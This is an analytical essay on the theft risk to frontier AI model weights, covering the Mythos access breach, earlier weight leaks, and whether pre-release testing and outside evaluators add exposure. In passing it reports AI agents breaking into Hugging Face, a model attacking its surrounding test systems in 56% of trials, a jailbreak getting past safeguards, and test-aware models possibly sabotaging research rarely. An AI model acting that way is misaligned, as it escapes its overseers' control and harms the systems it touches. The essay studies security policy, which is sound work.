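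David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the breach. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so partner companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also guessed that if a random Discord group could get in, "it's already been breached by China". The group had a member with a contractor's access, so the breach shows a weakness at one contractor. An intelligence service could have recruited someone in a similar job, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had.

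Two months later, the US government reportedly had a similar suspicion about Anthropic's next models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan (2026), summarizing the same outlet's reporting in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, gives a slightly different account, in which the government suspected that the group had used a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) that Amazon's researchers had also found in Claude Fable 5. The outlet could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China.

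Fable 5 had been on sale for three days by then, so anyone who used a jailbreak on it was misusing a released model. Neither account alleges that anyone copied weights. The government's response shows how quickly a developer can end access. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. If the suspected group had only had access, it lost that access too, but the shutdown would not have stopped it from running a copy of the weights.

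### Weights that circulated early

People have obtained weights before a developer meant to publish them, or when it had no plan to publish them. The best-known cases are from 2022 to 2024.

| Model | When the copy spread | Planned publication | How early | Where the copy came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Mid-August 2022 | 22 August 2022 | Less than two weeks | Probably someone with early research access |
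| SDXL 0.9 | Early July 2023 | 26 July 2023, as version 1.0 | About three weeks | Probably someone with research access |
| "Miqu", from Mistral | Late January 2024 | None | Does not apply | An employee of an early customer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | About a day | Not publicly known |

Stability AI, the company behind the two image generators, had given the weights to researchers and intended to publish the finished models. Meta was also about to publish Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model at the time, when a copy of about 800 gigabytes appeared online the day before release and spread through file-sharing software. These leaks embarrassed the developers but barely changed who could use the models, and neither company had much reason to guard the files as closely as a developer that never planned to release them would.

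The Miqu leak is more relevant to closed models. After someone posted a model online under that name, users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral sold but had not published. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. He said that Mistral had finished pre-training it on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023). The weights became public about four months after that. The copy stored each weight less precisely than the original, which a thief might also do to get past a limit on outgoing data. Mistral had marked the copy so that it could be recognised, but such a mark can only help to identify a leak after it happens.

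According to Mensch, Mistral had shared the model fairly openly with customers, so Miqu isn't evidence that an outsider could break into a developer's systems and take a closely guarded model. The other cases aren't either, because the copies apparently came from people who were allowed to have them or from an unknown source. Meta's first Llama model had spread in a similar way in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.

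These leaks do show how quickly weights can get out once a developer hands out copies. When there are many recipients, one who is careless or thinks the model should be public is enough to cause a leak. The developer may be unable to tell who leaked the weights, and suing or firing that person would not get the files back. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the model on its own servers and letting partners send requests to it, even if some partners share their logins.

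The best-known breaches of 2026, such as the Discord group's use of Mythos and the publication of company information, did not involve leaked weights, so they add nothing to the evidence from 2022 to 2024 on how weights leak. The developers most worth stealing from now guard their weights more closely than Stability AI or Mistral did in those years.

### Whether secrecy protects a model

In March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, details of the model appeared in a publicly accessible database. Fortune was the first to report that the model existed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Vedomosti's *Anthropic расследует возможный взлом Claude Mythos* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, attributes the exposure to human error. It adds that the source code of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, later became public. Neither mistake gave outsiders the weights of Mythos Preview or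 a way to use it.

The mistake revealed the model's existence one to five weeks before Anthropic announced it, depending on which day in March this happened. The announcement came 42 days after the model's first internal use. Between the mistake's discovery and the announcement, anyone planning a theft knew of a particular model to look for.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides "some degree of security through obscurity". Someone who doesn't know about a model can't search for its name, ask an employee about it or judge whether stealing it is worth the risk. The Discord group needed information from an earlier leak to find Mythos, which supports this. But the group existed to look for unannounced models, which shows that secrecy has limits.

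Secrecy probably protects less against a state, which is likely to target a frontier developer whatever models the developer has. Secrecy hides only how good a new model is and when it will be ready, and a spy already inside the company may know both before the public does. It therefore works best against casual or poorly informed attackers, and ordinary access controls should stop most of those anyway.

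External testing and public announcements both make a model harder to hide, announcements more so. External testers have to know that the model exists and may learn what it can do, but they can be bound to secrecy. An announcement is visible to everyone, including potential thieves. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, 27 days before the first customers got the model. Publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests before launch has the same effect, and more alarming results make the model more attractive to thieves.

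METR still objects to companies developing models in secret and announcing them only at release. It argues that theft, internal misuse and loss of control can harm people outside the company, so those people should know about the risk and be able to have independent experts examine the company's precautions. Private testing by a few chosen organisations doesn't meet that need. METR also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, since outsiders otherwise have to rely on what the company says about itself.

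A developer can meet part of METR's demand without giving a thief much help. METR compares disclosing dangerous abilities to disclosing zero-day flaws, which responsible researchers don't do as soon as they find one. A company could publish its rules for securing unreleased models, tell a regulator what a new model can do, and wait to tell the public until it has better defences in place. This would keep most of the benefit of obscurity, which is temporary anyway. Keeping everything secret until launch adds little protection against the most capable thieves, and it stops outsiders from asking whether the company could withstand them. Because one badly configured database can end that secrecy, I would be wary of counting it as a security measure at all.

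### What the absence of a known theft can show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025. However, the public would usually learn of a theft only if the developer noticed an intrusion and worked out that the weights had left its systems, and someone then disclosed it. Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose a theft, and California's SB 53 would rarely require them to report one.

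The Mythos case shows that whether a breach becomes public can depend on the intruders. The Discord group had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg reported it. Bloomberg had a source and a demonstration because people involved were willing to show what they had done. Intruders who wanted to keep their access would not have spoken to a journalist. It isn't clear whether Anthropic already knew about the breach.

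How much the silence tells us therefore depends on the thief. Let d be the chance that any one theft becomes public, and suppose that n thefts have happened, each with the same independent chance. The probability that none of them is publicly known is:

(1 − d)^n

If a theft by criminals who want a ransom, or by people who want to post the model online, has an 80% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about neither of two such thefts is 4%. If a theft by an intelligence service has a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of ten such thefts is 35%. The 80% and 10% figures are invented, but the large difference between the two kinds of thief is realistic. Miqu and the early copies of Llama became public because people posted them for others to use, while a spy agency would try to hide what it had.

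The absence of a known theft is fairly good evidence that nobody had posted a closed frontier model's weights publicly by the end of 2025, but much weaker evidence that no state had copied them. For theft by a rival company, the strength of the evidence is somewhere in between. If the company sold a stolen model under its own name, users might notice the resemblance, as they did with Miqu. But distillation can also make one model's answers resemble another's, so the resemblance alone wouldn't prove that the company had stolen weights.

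Even if no model weights have been stolen, that wouldn't prove that the defences work. Capable attackers may not have tried yet, or may have preferred to steal research methods. The lack of reported thefts isn't evidence of a hidden one either, since we would also expect no reports if nothing had happened. Records of failed attempts would be more informative, especially if they showed how far each intruder got before the company noticed. Representative Khanna has requested data on such attempts, and full answers would provide some of this evidence, but only about attempts the companies detected.

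## Does waiting longer add theft risk?

A thief can take a finished model's weights on any day before its launch, so it is easy to conclude that long safety testing makes theft more dangerous. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist.
2. Longer testing postpones the model's release.
3. Each added week brings an added chance of theft before release.
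4. A theft before release does more harm than a theft after it.

If all four are true, each extra week of testing adds to the risk of theft, and the developer should weigh that risk against what the testing might find. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since no known author makes the whole argument, though several have argued for parts of it.

### Where the argument comes from

METR came closest in January 2025. Its post contrasts AI models with cars, toys and medical devices, where testing before sale works because most of the danger falls on the customer, whereas a powerful model can harm the public while still inside the company. METR thinks dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology are better comparisons, because society expects their developers to have strong security long before any deployment. It says testing before deployment "does little to address harms from model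 theft".

METR therefore supports the premise that weights are at risk as soon as they exist. It objects that a test at the end of development comes too late to prevent theft, but it doesn't claim that the test makes theft more likely. In its footnotes, it calls testing before deployment "likely a necessary measure" and says developers should not stop doing it. An argument against long testing also needs the other three premises, which METR doesn't supply.

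Part of the premise about harm comes from Delaney and Acharya, who point out that whoever steals a model already on sale is still months behind the leader. AI Futures Notes opposes long delays before public launch, but mostly for reasons unrelated to theft. It does mention that an attempt to keep a very dangerous model from the public could fail if, for example, somebody else stole the weights and deployed them. A footnote adds that a model too dangerous to deploy might also be too dangerous to train, partly because its weights could get out.

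In a working paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds that for many settings of his models, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. During such a pause, the developer would be storing the most valuable weights in the world. In the abstract, Bostrom lists safety progress and the discounting of future benefits among the factors in his models, but not theft. He does warn that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A pause with badly guarded weights would be a clear example.

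### Whether longer testing postpones release

Testing delays a launch only if it finishes after everything else. Suppose post-training takes ten weeks and safety testing runs alongside it for eight. Two more weeks of testing would not change the launch date, but three would delay it by a week. GPT-4 was probably closer to this example than to a finished product waiting for test results, because OpenAI spent much of the seven months before release alternating between testing the model and retraining it.

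Test results can also delay a launch even when the tests are quick. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, attributes the company's concern about GPT-6 Astra to evaluations from "the past few days". OpenAI had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. It launched the model 27 days later, and says it used the time to build and test protections. The test results seem to have delayed Astra much more than the testing itself did.

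Developers can also use results like these to decide how well to guard the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) based a model's required security on tests of its dangerous abilities. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons needed strong protection against theft by criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic tested versions without safety training, since a thief could remove that training, and left a margin in case somebody stole the model in the following months and improved it.

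A developer that skipped such tests might launch sooner, but it would be storing weights without knowing how dangerous they were. So testing can lower the hazard rate if the developer acts on the results, and early results are the most useful. Getting them needn't take long. Anthropic wanted to finish testing and decide on protections within about a month of finding that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested.

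### What a delay does to total exposure

Each week of delay adds a chance of theft before release, unless the hazard rate is zero. If the developer had launched on time, however, the weights would still have been on its servers that week and could still have been stolen. The risk added by the delay is therefore the difference between the theft risk in a week before launch and in a week after it.

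To calculate that difference, count the exposure from the day the model is finished until some fixed date S months later. Suppose the developer launches after T months. Before launch the hazard rate is h₁ and a theft would do harm H₁. After launch they are h₂ and H₂. Then:

Exposure = T × h₁ × H₁ + (S − T) × h₂ × H₂

If the developer delays the launch by d months, the time before launch becomes T + d and the time after it becomes S − T − d. Subtracting the old exposure from the new one leaves:

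Change = d × (h₁ × H₁ − h₂ × H₂)

Delaying the launch increases total exposure if the hazard rate times the harm is higher before launch than after it, and reduces exposure if it is lower. The rates and harms should be those for the weeks of the delay, but how long the model has already waited doesn't otherwise matter. If harm halves every four months both before and after launch, a week's delay after seven months changes exposure 30% as much as one at the start.

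As an invented example, suppose a theft does 100 units of harm before launch and 60 after it, because rivals can buy access once the model is released. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a month throughout. The expected harm is then 1 unit a month before launch and 0.6 units a month after it, so delaying the launch by two months adds 2 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.8 units.

Now suppose the developer serves its customers by copying the weights to data centres in several countries, some of them owned by other companies, which doubles the hazard rate to 2%. The exposure after launch becomes 1.2 units a month, so a two-month delay reduces the total by 2 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.4 units. At these levels of harm, waiting reduces exposure whenever launching would raise the hazard rate by more than two-thirds.

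A launch probably raises the hazard rate for most closed models, because it puts the weights on more machines and gives a thief more outgoing traffic to hide in, while the copies in the research environment usually stay where they are. Research systems may be less well guarded than the servers that customers use. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges (permanent access rights). That suggests it used to have too many of both. But launching a model doesn't fix such weaknesses. The hazard rate would fall after launch only if the developer cleared out the research copies or tightened security, or if attackers moved on to a newer model. Nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate the size of these effects.

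The formula leaves out one downside of waiting. Rivals can't learn from a model's answers until it is on sale, so they may catch up later if the launch is delayed. Stolen weights would then stay valuable for longer, even after the launch.

### Whether a theft before release does more harm

An unreleased model is worth more than a released one to a thief who wants to compete with the developer. Whether this also holds for a thief who wants to break into computers depends on what the version on sale can be used for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with ordinary access, the model completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate an attack on a software flaw. The rate was 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders.

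Most of the difference comes from safeguards rather than ability. A thief could train the model to stop refusing and would avoid OpenAI's filters, so stolen weights might perform close to the higher figure. When OpenAI released Astra, ordinary customers, including criminals with ordinary accounts, got almost none of this ability. A hacker would therefore have gained about as much by stealing the weights the day after launch as the day before. If theft does the same harm before and after launch, the effect of a delay depends only on the hazard rate, and a delay reduces exposure if launching would raise that rate.

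Defenders are less prepared for a model they have not been able to use. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers, but a thief with Astra could have found and used others like them. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. So a thief who took Astra in August would have had a large but limited advantage over anyone using the best OpenAI model then on sale.

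Waiting reduces this advantage only if defenders can use the model in the meantime to fix software flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. If the developer withholds the model from defenders too, the same flaws will still be there at launch.

Some thefts before release would do less harm than this suggests. The developer may still be training the model, so the thief would get a weaker version with more faults, like the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. Or the developer may soon discard the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A state or a large company could correct many faults with more training. A criminal group probably couldn't, and would be better off waiting for the release candidate.

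The premise therefore holds for a rival company that wants an ordinary commercial model. It is weaker for the most worrying models, because developers tend to restrict those models' most dangerous abilities even after release.

### What OpenAI did with Astra's delay

A delay could still be worthwhile if the developer used it to protect the weights. GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented test of this, because OpenAI described its security work in four posts over four weeks.

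The work began before Astra's hacking ability was known. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

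On 7 August, OpenAI said it was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models, along with isolated testing environments and tighter limits on network access. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 18 August it had completed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, but it had not yet moved many Astra workloads to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

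OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra did have critical hacking ability and that its safeguards were strong enough for release. By then it had restarted its largest training run, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, lists checkpoint encryption among the steps the company had already taken.

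| Measure | Main purpose, as OpenAI describes it | Likely effect on theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting checkpoints and tightening access to them | Securing Astra during development and internal use | Direct: a stolen file is useless without the key, though a server must decrypt the weights to run them |
| Isolating workloads from the internet | Stopping one compromised workload from opening a route out | Useful: a thief also needs a route out |
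| Reducing standing privileges | Hardening the research environment | Useful: fewer accounts are worth hijacking |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Catching unauthorised behaviour by the model | Small, unless the thief works through the model or the model tries to copy itself |
| Pausing workloads that fall short | Preventing risky work until controls are ready | Useful while it lasts: fewer machines need the weights |
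| Detecting attempts to remove weights | Protecting the weights | Direct, if it works |

OpenAI aimed most of this work at the model's own conduct. In its 1 September post, OpenAI named malicious people using Astra and Astra acting without authorisation as the two routes to severe harm, and did not include theft. The system card covers theft in a short section on general security, which lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, an insider-risk programme, and measures to detect removal of the weights. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had shown how urgent they were.

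The company also gives much better evidence about Astra's conduct than about the security of its weights. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The security section of the system card has no comparable figure for how often simulated attempts to steal the weights failed, and it cites no outside audit of the controls. All of these are the company's own claims. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) notes that the *Financial Times* had just reported the end of OpenAI's central team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

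If the claims are accurate, a small improvement in security would have been enough to make the delay worthwhile. With the invented harms of 100 and 60 units and a constant hazard rate of 1% a month, a 27-day delay adds about 0.36 units of exposure. The six months after launch would add 3.6 units at the same rate. Cutting the hazard rate by 10% for those six months would therefore offset the exposure added by the delay, and encryption with better access controls could plausibly achieve that.

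This calculation assumes that OpenAI could not have made the same improvements without delaying the launch. But it could have encrypted Astra's checkpoints while the model was on sale. A launch might have taken engineers away from the security work, but OpenAI hasn't said so. Pausing internal workloads probably reduced the risk of theft sooner than postponing the launch did, because those workloads were already using the weights. Astra's case shows that a developer can do a good deal of security work during a delay of a few weeks, but not how much the hazard rate fell or whether the delay was necessary.

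OpenAI also did not start strengthening the protection of Astra's weights until it had a version capable enough to cause alarm. A thief already inside its systems on 6 August would have faced only the older controls.

### Testing and securing models earlier

METR recommends doing both the testing and the security work sooner. It wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building any model that needs stronger protections than the developer has. A developer that tests checkpoints during training will have finished much of the testing by the time training ends, and will know earlier what it needs to guard.

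Tests on early checkpoints can miss abilities that appear later, as the outside tests of GPT-4 may have done. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required a forecast of how further training and better prompting would change the results, but it described those forecasts as informal and the underlying questions as open. The developer still needs a final check on the release candidate, but it can be shorter because it only has to look for what has changed.

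METR also says developers should secure their existing weights before building more powerful models. Anthropic has done this at least once. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic expected that a future model might require stronger safeguards, so it began putting them in place while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. It then launched Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards active.

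In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that if it had a model that needed the stronger security standard but could not yet meet that standard, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability until it could. Once it met the standard, training could continue even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not ready. This order is sensible because a model can be stolen during training, before any customer can use it. It also shortens the dangerous part of the time before release without requiring an earlier launch.

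The standard covered criminals, corporate spies and untargeted campaigns by states, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic. It also excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that models at this level would not make these attackers much more dangerous. Even so, the standard excluded the attackers most likely to steal an unreleased model.

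In an early version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to pause the development of larger models or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and withdrew its commitment to pause, Axios reported. Anthropic argued in the new text that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic can still secure its weights before training a stronger model, but it no longer promises to stop if it has not.

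### Deleting weights that a developer can't protect

Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic already had a model that it could not adequately protect, it would first look for an interim measure that gave the same level of protection, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no such measure was possible, the policy stated, "we will delete model weights". Anthropic expected this to be necessary only rarely.

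Deleting the model ends the risk of theft if the developer finds every copy and nobody has already stolen one. But it also throws away a training run that may have cost close to $1 billion, and a company would be very reluctant to do that to prevent a theft that might never happen. Moving the model to an isolated network is more realistic because the developer can still test it there. Most of the company's staff and systems can't use it, though, which gives the company a reason to finish the security work quickly.

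The deletion promise may no longer be current policy, so it needs checking before it is cited. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a complete rewrite based on published safety goals and regular Risk Reports. In 2025, the promise appeared in a section on restricting deployment and scaling. The contents list of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no such section, though the promise may survive elsewhere in the document. Even while the older policy was in force, the deletion promise could have conflicted with Anthropic's later promise to keep the weights of every released model.

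### Releasing sooner

AI Futures Notes recommends a shorter wait unless the company also slows its development and internal use of models. The main reason is to prevent a model with bad goals from shaping its successors unseen. A footnote suggests that companies should publicly release models that could automate most AI research before using them for their own research. However, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing down research.

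Under that footnote's rule, rivals would get access to a model before the developer had gained much from it, so a thief who wanted a commercial lead would have little reason to steal it. According to the post, this early access would increase misuse in the near term, but delay has an unclear effect over the next one to five years and is probably harmful in the long run.

Theft exposure measures only the harm from theft, so it leaves out misuse by people who get access through the launch. A developer that sells a dangerous model to everyone reduces the harm that a theft would add, but partly because people who might have stolen the model can now use it anyway. In the extreme case, the developer publishes the weights, and exposure falls to zero that day because every would-be thief can download the model for free. Theft exposure is therefore a poor guide to when to launch a model such as Mythos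 Preview, unless the developer also counts the misuse that would follow. A shorter wait is easier to defend for an ordinary upgrade that few people could misuse.

The condition about internal use also applies to theft. If staff and automated systems use a model heavily while its launch is on hold, the weights are on many machines and the hazard rate stays high. If the developer instead moves most copies to isolated storage, a long wait can be safer than a launch. Suppose isolation halves the hazard rate in the earlier example, from 1% a month to 0.5%, until the model goes on sale. Exposure is then 0.5 units a month before launch and 0.6 after it, so each month of delay reduces the total by 0.1 units.

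## Does testing by outsiders add theft risk?

Outside testing can run for weeks without delaying a launch and still raise the risk of theft, because every tester brings more people, accounts and machines into contact with the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran its slowest biology tests, including attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, on an earlier snapshot. It then used quick automated tests to check that the snapshot performed as well as the released version. This saved time, but the snapshot was a helpful-only version, so people could use a model without trained-in refusals before the final version was ready.

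How much theft risk outside access adds depends mostly on what the tester can reach.

### What each form of access exposes

| Form of access | What the tester can reach | What an intruder in the tester's systems could take |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | The model's answers | Answers, until the developer closes the account |
| Queries to a version with fewer safeguards | Answers that the public version would refuse to give | More dangerous answers, until the developer closes the account |
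| Queries that also return the model's raw reasoning | Answers and the working behind them | Good material for training a rival model |
| Work on the developer's own machines | Internal systems, possibly including the weights | Little, if the tester takes nothing away |
| A copy of the weights held elsewhere | The whole model | The whole model, permanently |

If a tester sends queries through an interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the tester's login gets only temporary use of the model, as the Discord group did with Mythos Preview. An attacker could still use the interface to break into the developer's network, and an interface built in a hurry for a few testers may have more flaws than the public one.

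Testers need versions with fewer safeguards because otherwise they would mostly be measuring refusals. OpenAI says that when SecureBio tested GPT-5 with its safeguards on, the model refused every prompt in the long-form and agent tests. In the agent tests, the helpful-only version did much better than experienced people. An intruder with SecureBio's login could have asked that version for the same help. OpenAI regards the weights of these versions as a separate target for theft and says it has extra controls to stop anyone taking them.

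Some research requires more than the model's answers. To study the calculations inside a model, a tester has to work with the weights while the model runs. Toner's suggestion of an auditor on the developer's premises would allow this without creating another copy of the weights. The auditor would have an insider's opportunities to steal them, but the developer could apply the same checks as it does to its own staff, such as requiring a second person to approve access.

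Giving a tester a copy of the model is much riskier than the other forms of access. The developer can't watch the machine that holds the copy and has to trust the tester's security. The copy can also be stolen at any time until the tester deletes it, even if the test was short.

### What testers have had

Where developers and testers have described the method of access in detail, it was usually an interface. SecureBio used one for GPT-5. METR (2026) used OpenAI's programming interface to access the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards, and to see the model's raw reasoning. According to the list by miclchen, Google gave its outside testers "black-box" access to Gemini 1.5 Pro, meaning they could send queries but not look inside the model.

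Anthropic's wording is less clear. In its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it says that it "shared a pre-release snapshot" with the UK AI Security Institute. The phrase doesn't establish whether Anthropic sent the institute a file or only gave it access to the model. The institute was testing whether the models would sabotage safety research in simulated work sessions, and it could run those tests through an interface.

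Some of the interfaces had limits that also help against theft. OpenAI capped the rate at which Apollo Research could request GPT-5's internal reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI launched in November 2025, the connection that showed the model's reasoning came "without zero data retention", meaning OpenAI had not promised to discard what METR sent and received. A developer that keeps such records can look for signs that someone else is using a tester's account, but the tester gives up some privacy because the developer could read its test questions.

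METR's work on that model also allows a rough estimate of how much data a large outside evaluation involves. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens per attempt at a task, and checked 385 attempts for cheating. If every attempt had used its full allowance, the total would have been about 12.3 billion tokens, or 49 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Even if a hacker had taken over OpenAI's server and replaced all of this text with pieces of the weights, METR's traffic would have carried only about 1.2% of a four-terabyte weights file.

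For distillation, though, 12 billion tokens is a lot, since the Chinese campaigns that US agencies warned about also involved billions of tokens. Much of METR's total would have been text that the model re-read as it worked, which is less useful to a rival than new answers. Still, a tester's stolen login could give a rival training data before the model's release, and that data would be more valuable if it included raw reasoning. Limits on query volume are therefore worth having even though the login wouldn't give access to the weights.

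METR did both evaluations under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed its reports. Such an agreement helps keep an unreleased model secret, but it does not stop a hacker from breaking into the tester's systems. It also makes the tester a weaker public check on the company. METR says OpenAI did not change its conclusions, but could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

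### How long testers have had models

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that METR had an earlier checkpoint of the model for seven days. Other testers have had from a few working days to four weeks. The weekday counts in the table are calculated from the published dates and lengths, and include public holidays.

| Model | Tester | Time with the model | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
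| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | METR | 28 days from first checkpoint to launch, with 3 weeks of work | 20, with 15 of work | miclchen for the dates, OpenAI for the work |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 to 14 November 2025, when it sent OpenAI a preliminary report | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November 2025 | 6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
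| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 | miclchen |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The AEF-1 standard applies the same figure to "substantially novel systems", so a small upgrade might need less. METR's test of GPT-5 is the only one in the table that comes close to 20 days. METR got its first checkpoint 20 weekdays before the launch, but its work took about 15, and it isn't clear whether its access lasted until launch day. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given evaluators much more access than usual.

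These cases don't show whether testing periods are getting shorter. They involve different testers and different kinds of test, and miclchen warns that many developers never disclose how long outsiders had access to a model.

The lengths can also overstate how long a tester had the right version. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on the 7th. On the 11th, OpenAI told METR that the newer one was final. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected most of the results in its report after that warning, and sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on the 14th.

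Short access can leave a tester unable to give an assessment. Apollo Research received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no severe misbehaviour, but this proved little because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Designing better experiments would have taken much more time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. The UK institute did produce findings in its three working days, including that the model never sabotaged research in the institute's tests. But it tried only a limited number of scenarios and warned that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when sure it wouldn't be caught.

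Anthropic could have given Apollo 20 business days with Opus 4.6 by supplying a checkpoint in early January or postponing the launch by a little over two weeks. Only the postponement would have lengthened the pre-release window. An earlier checkpoint would have kept Apollo's account open for longer and given Apollo a less finished model to test. If the account only allowed queries, those seem like small drawbacks compared with the benefit of an assessment that Apollo had confidence in.

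### The US government as a tester

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the federal government access to models before release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is in development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

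The 30 days are thus a head start over the trusted partners, and general availability could come much later. Developers also don't have to wait the full 30 days, because taking part is voluntary and the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers keep control of when they release a model.

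Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. But BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days.

Mythos Preview shows how much the change from 90 days to 30 could matter. Selected partners got access 42 days after Anthropic's staff did, so a 30-day government test starting on the first day of internal use could have finished without delaying anyone. A 90-day test would have delayed the partners' use of the model to fix software flaws by 48 days.

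The order attaches conditions to the government's access, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. But it doesn't specify whether "access" means a login or a copy of the weights. WilmerHale lists the handling of weights among the terms developers will have to negotiate, along with the length of any test and whether operators of critical infrastructure also get the model. Of these terms, the handling of weights matters most for the risk of theft.

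Classified testing makes it more likely that a model's weights will be copied to another system. An agency can ask a model classified questions only on a system cleared to handle them. That could be a secure part of the developer's infrastructure or a government network, but using a government network would probably require putting the weights there. Some government testing of this general kind predates the order. Since February 2024, Anthropic has had an agreement with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic's description of the testing doesn't cover where the model runs.

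Government agencies may guard a copy of the model better than a small nonprofit would, and some have long experience protecting secrets from foreign spies. But they are also among those spies' main targets. A copy on a government network would give a hostile state a second place to attack, and the developer might never learn of a successful theft there.

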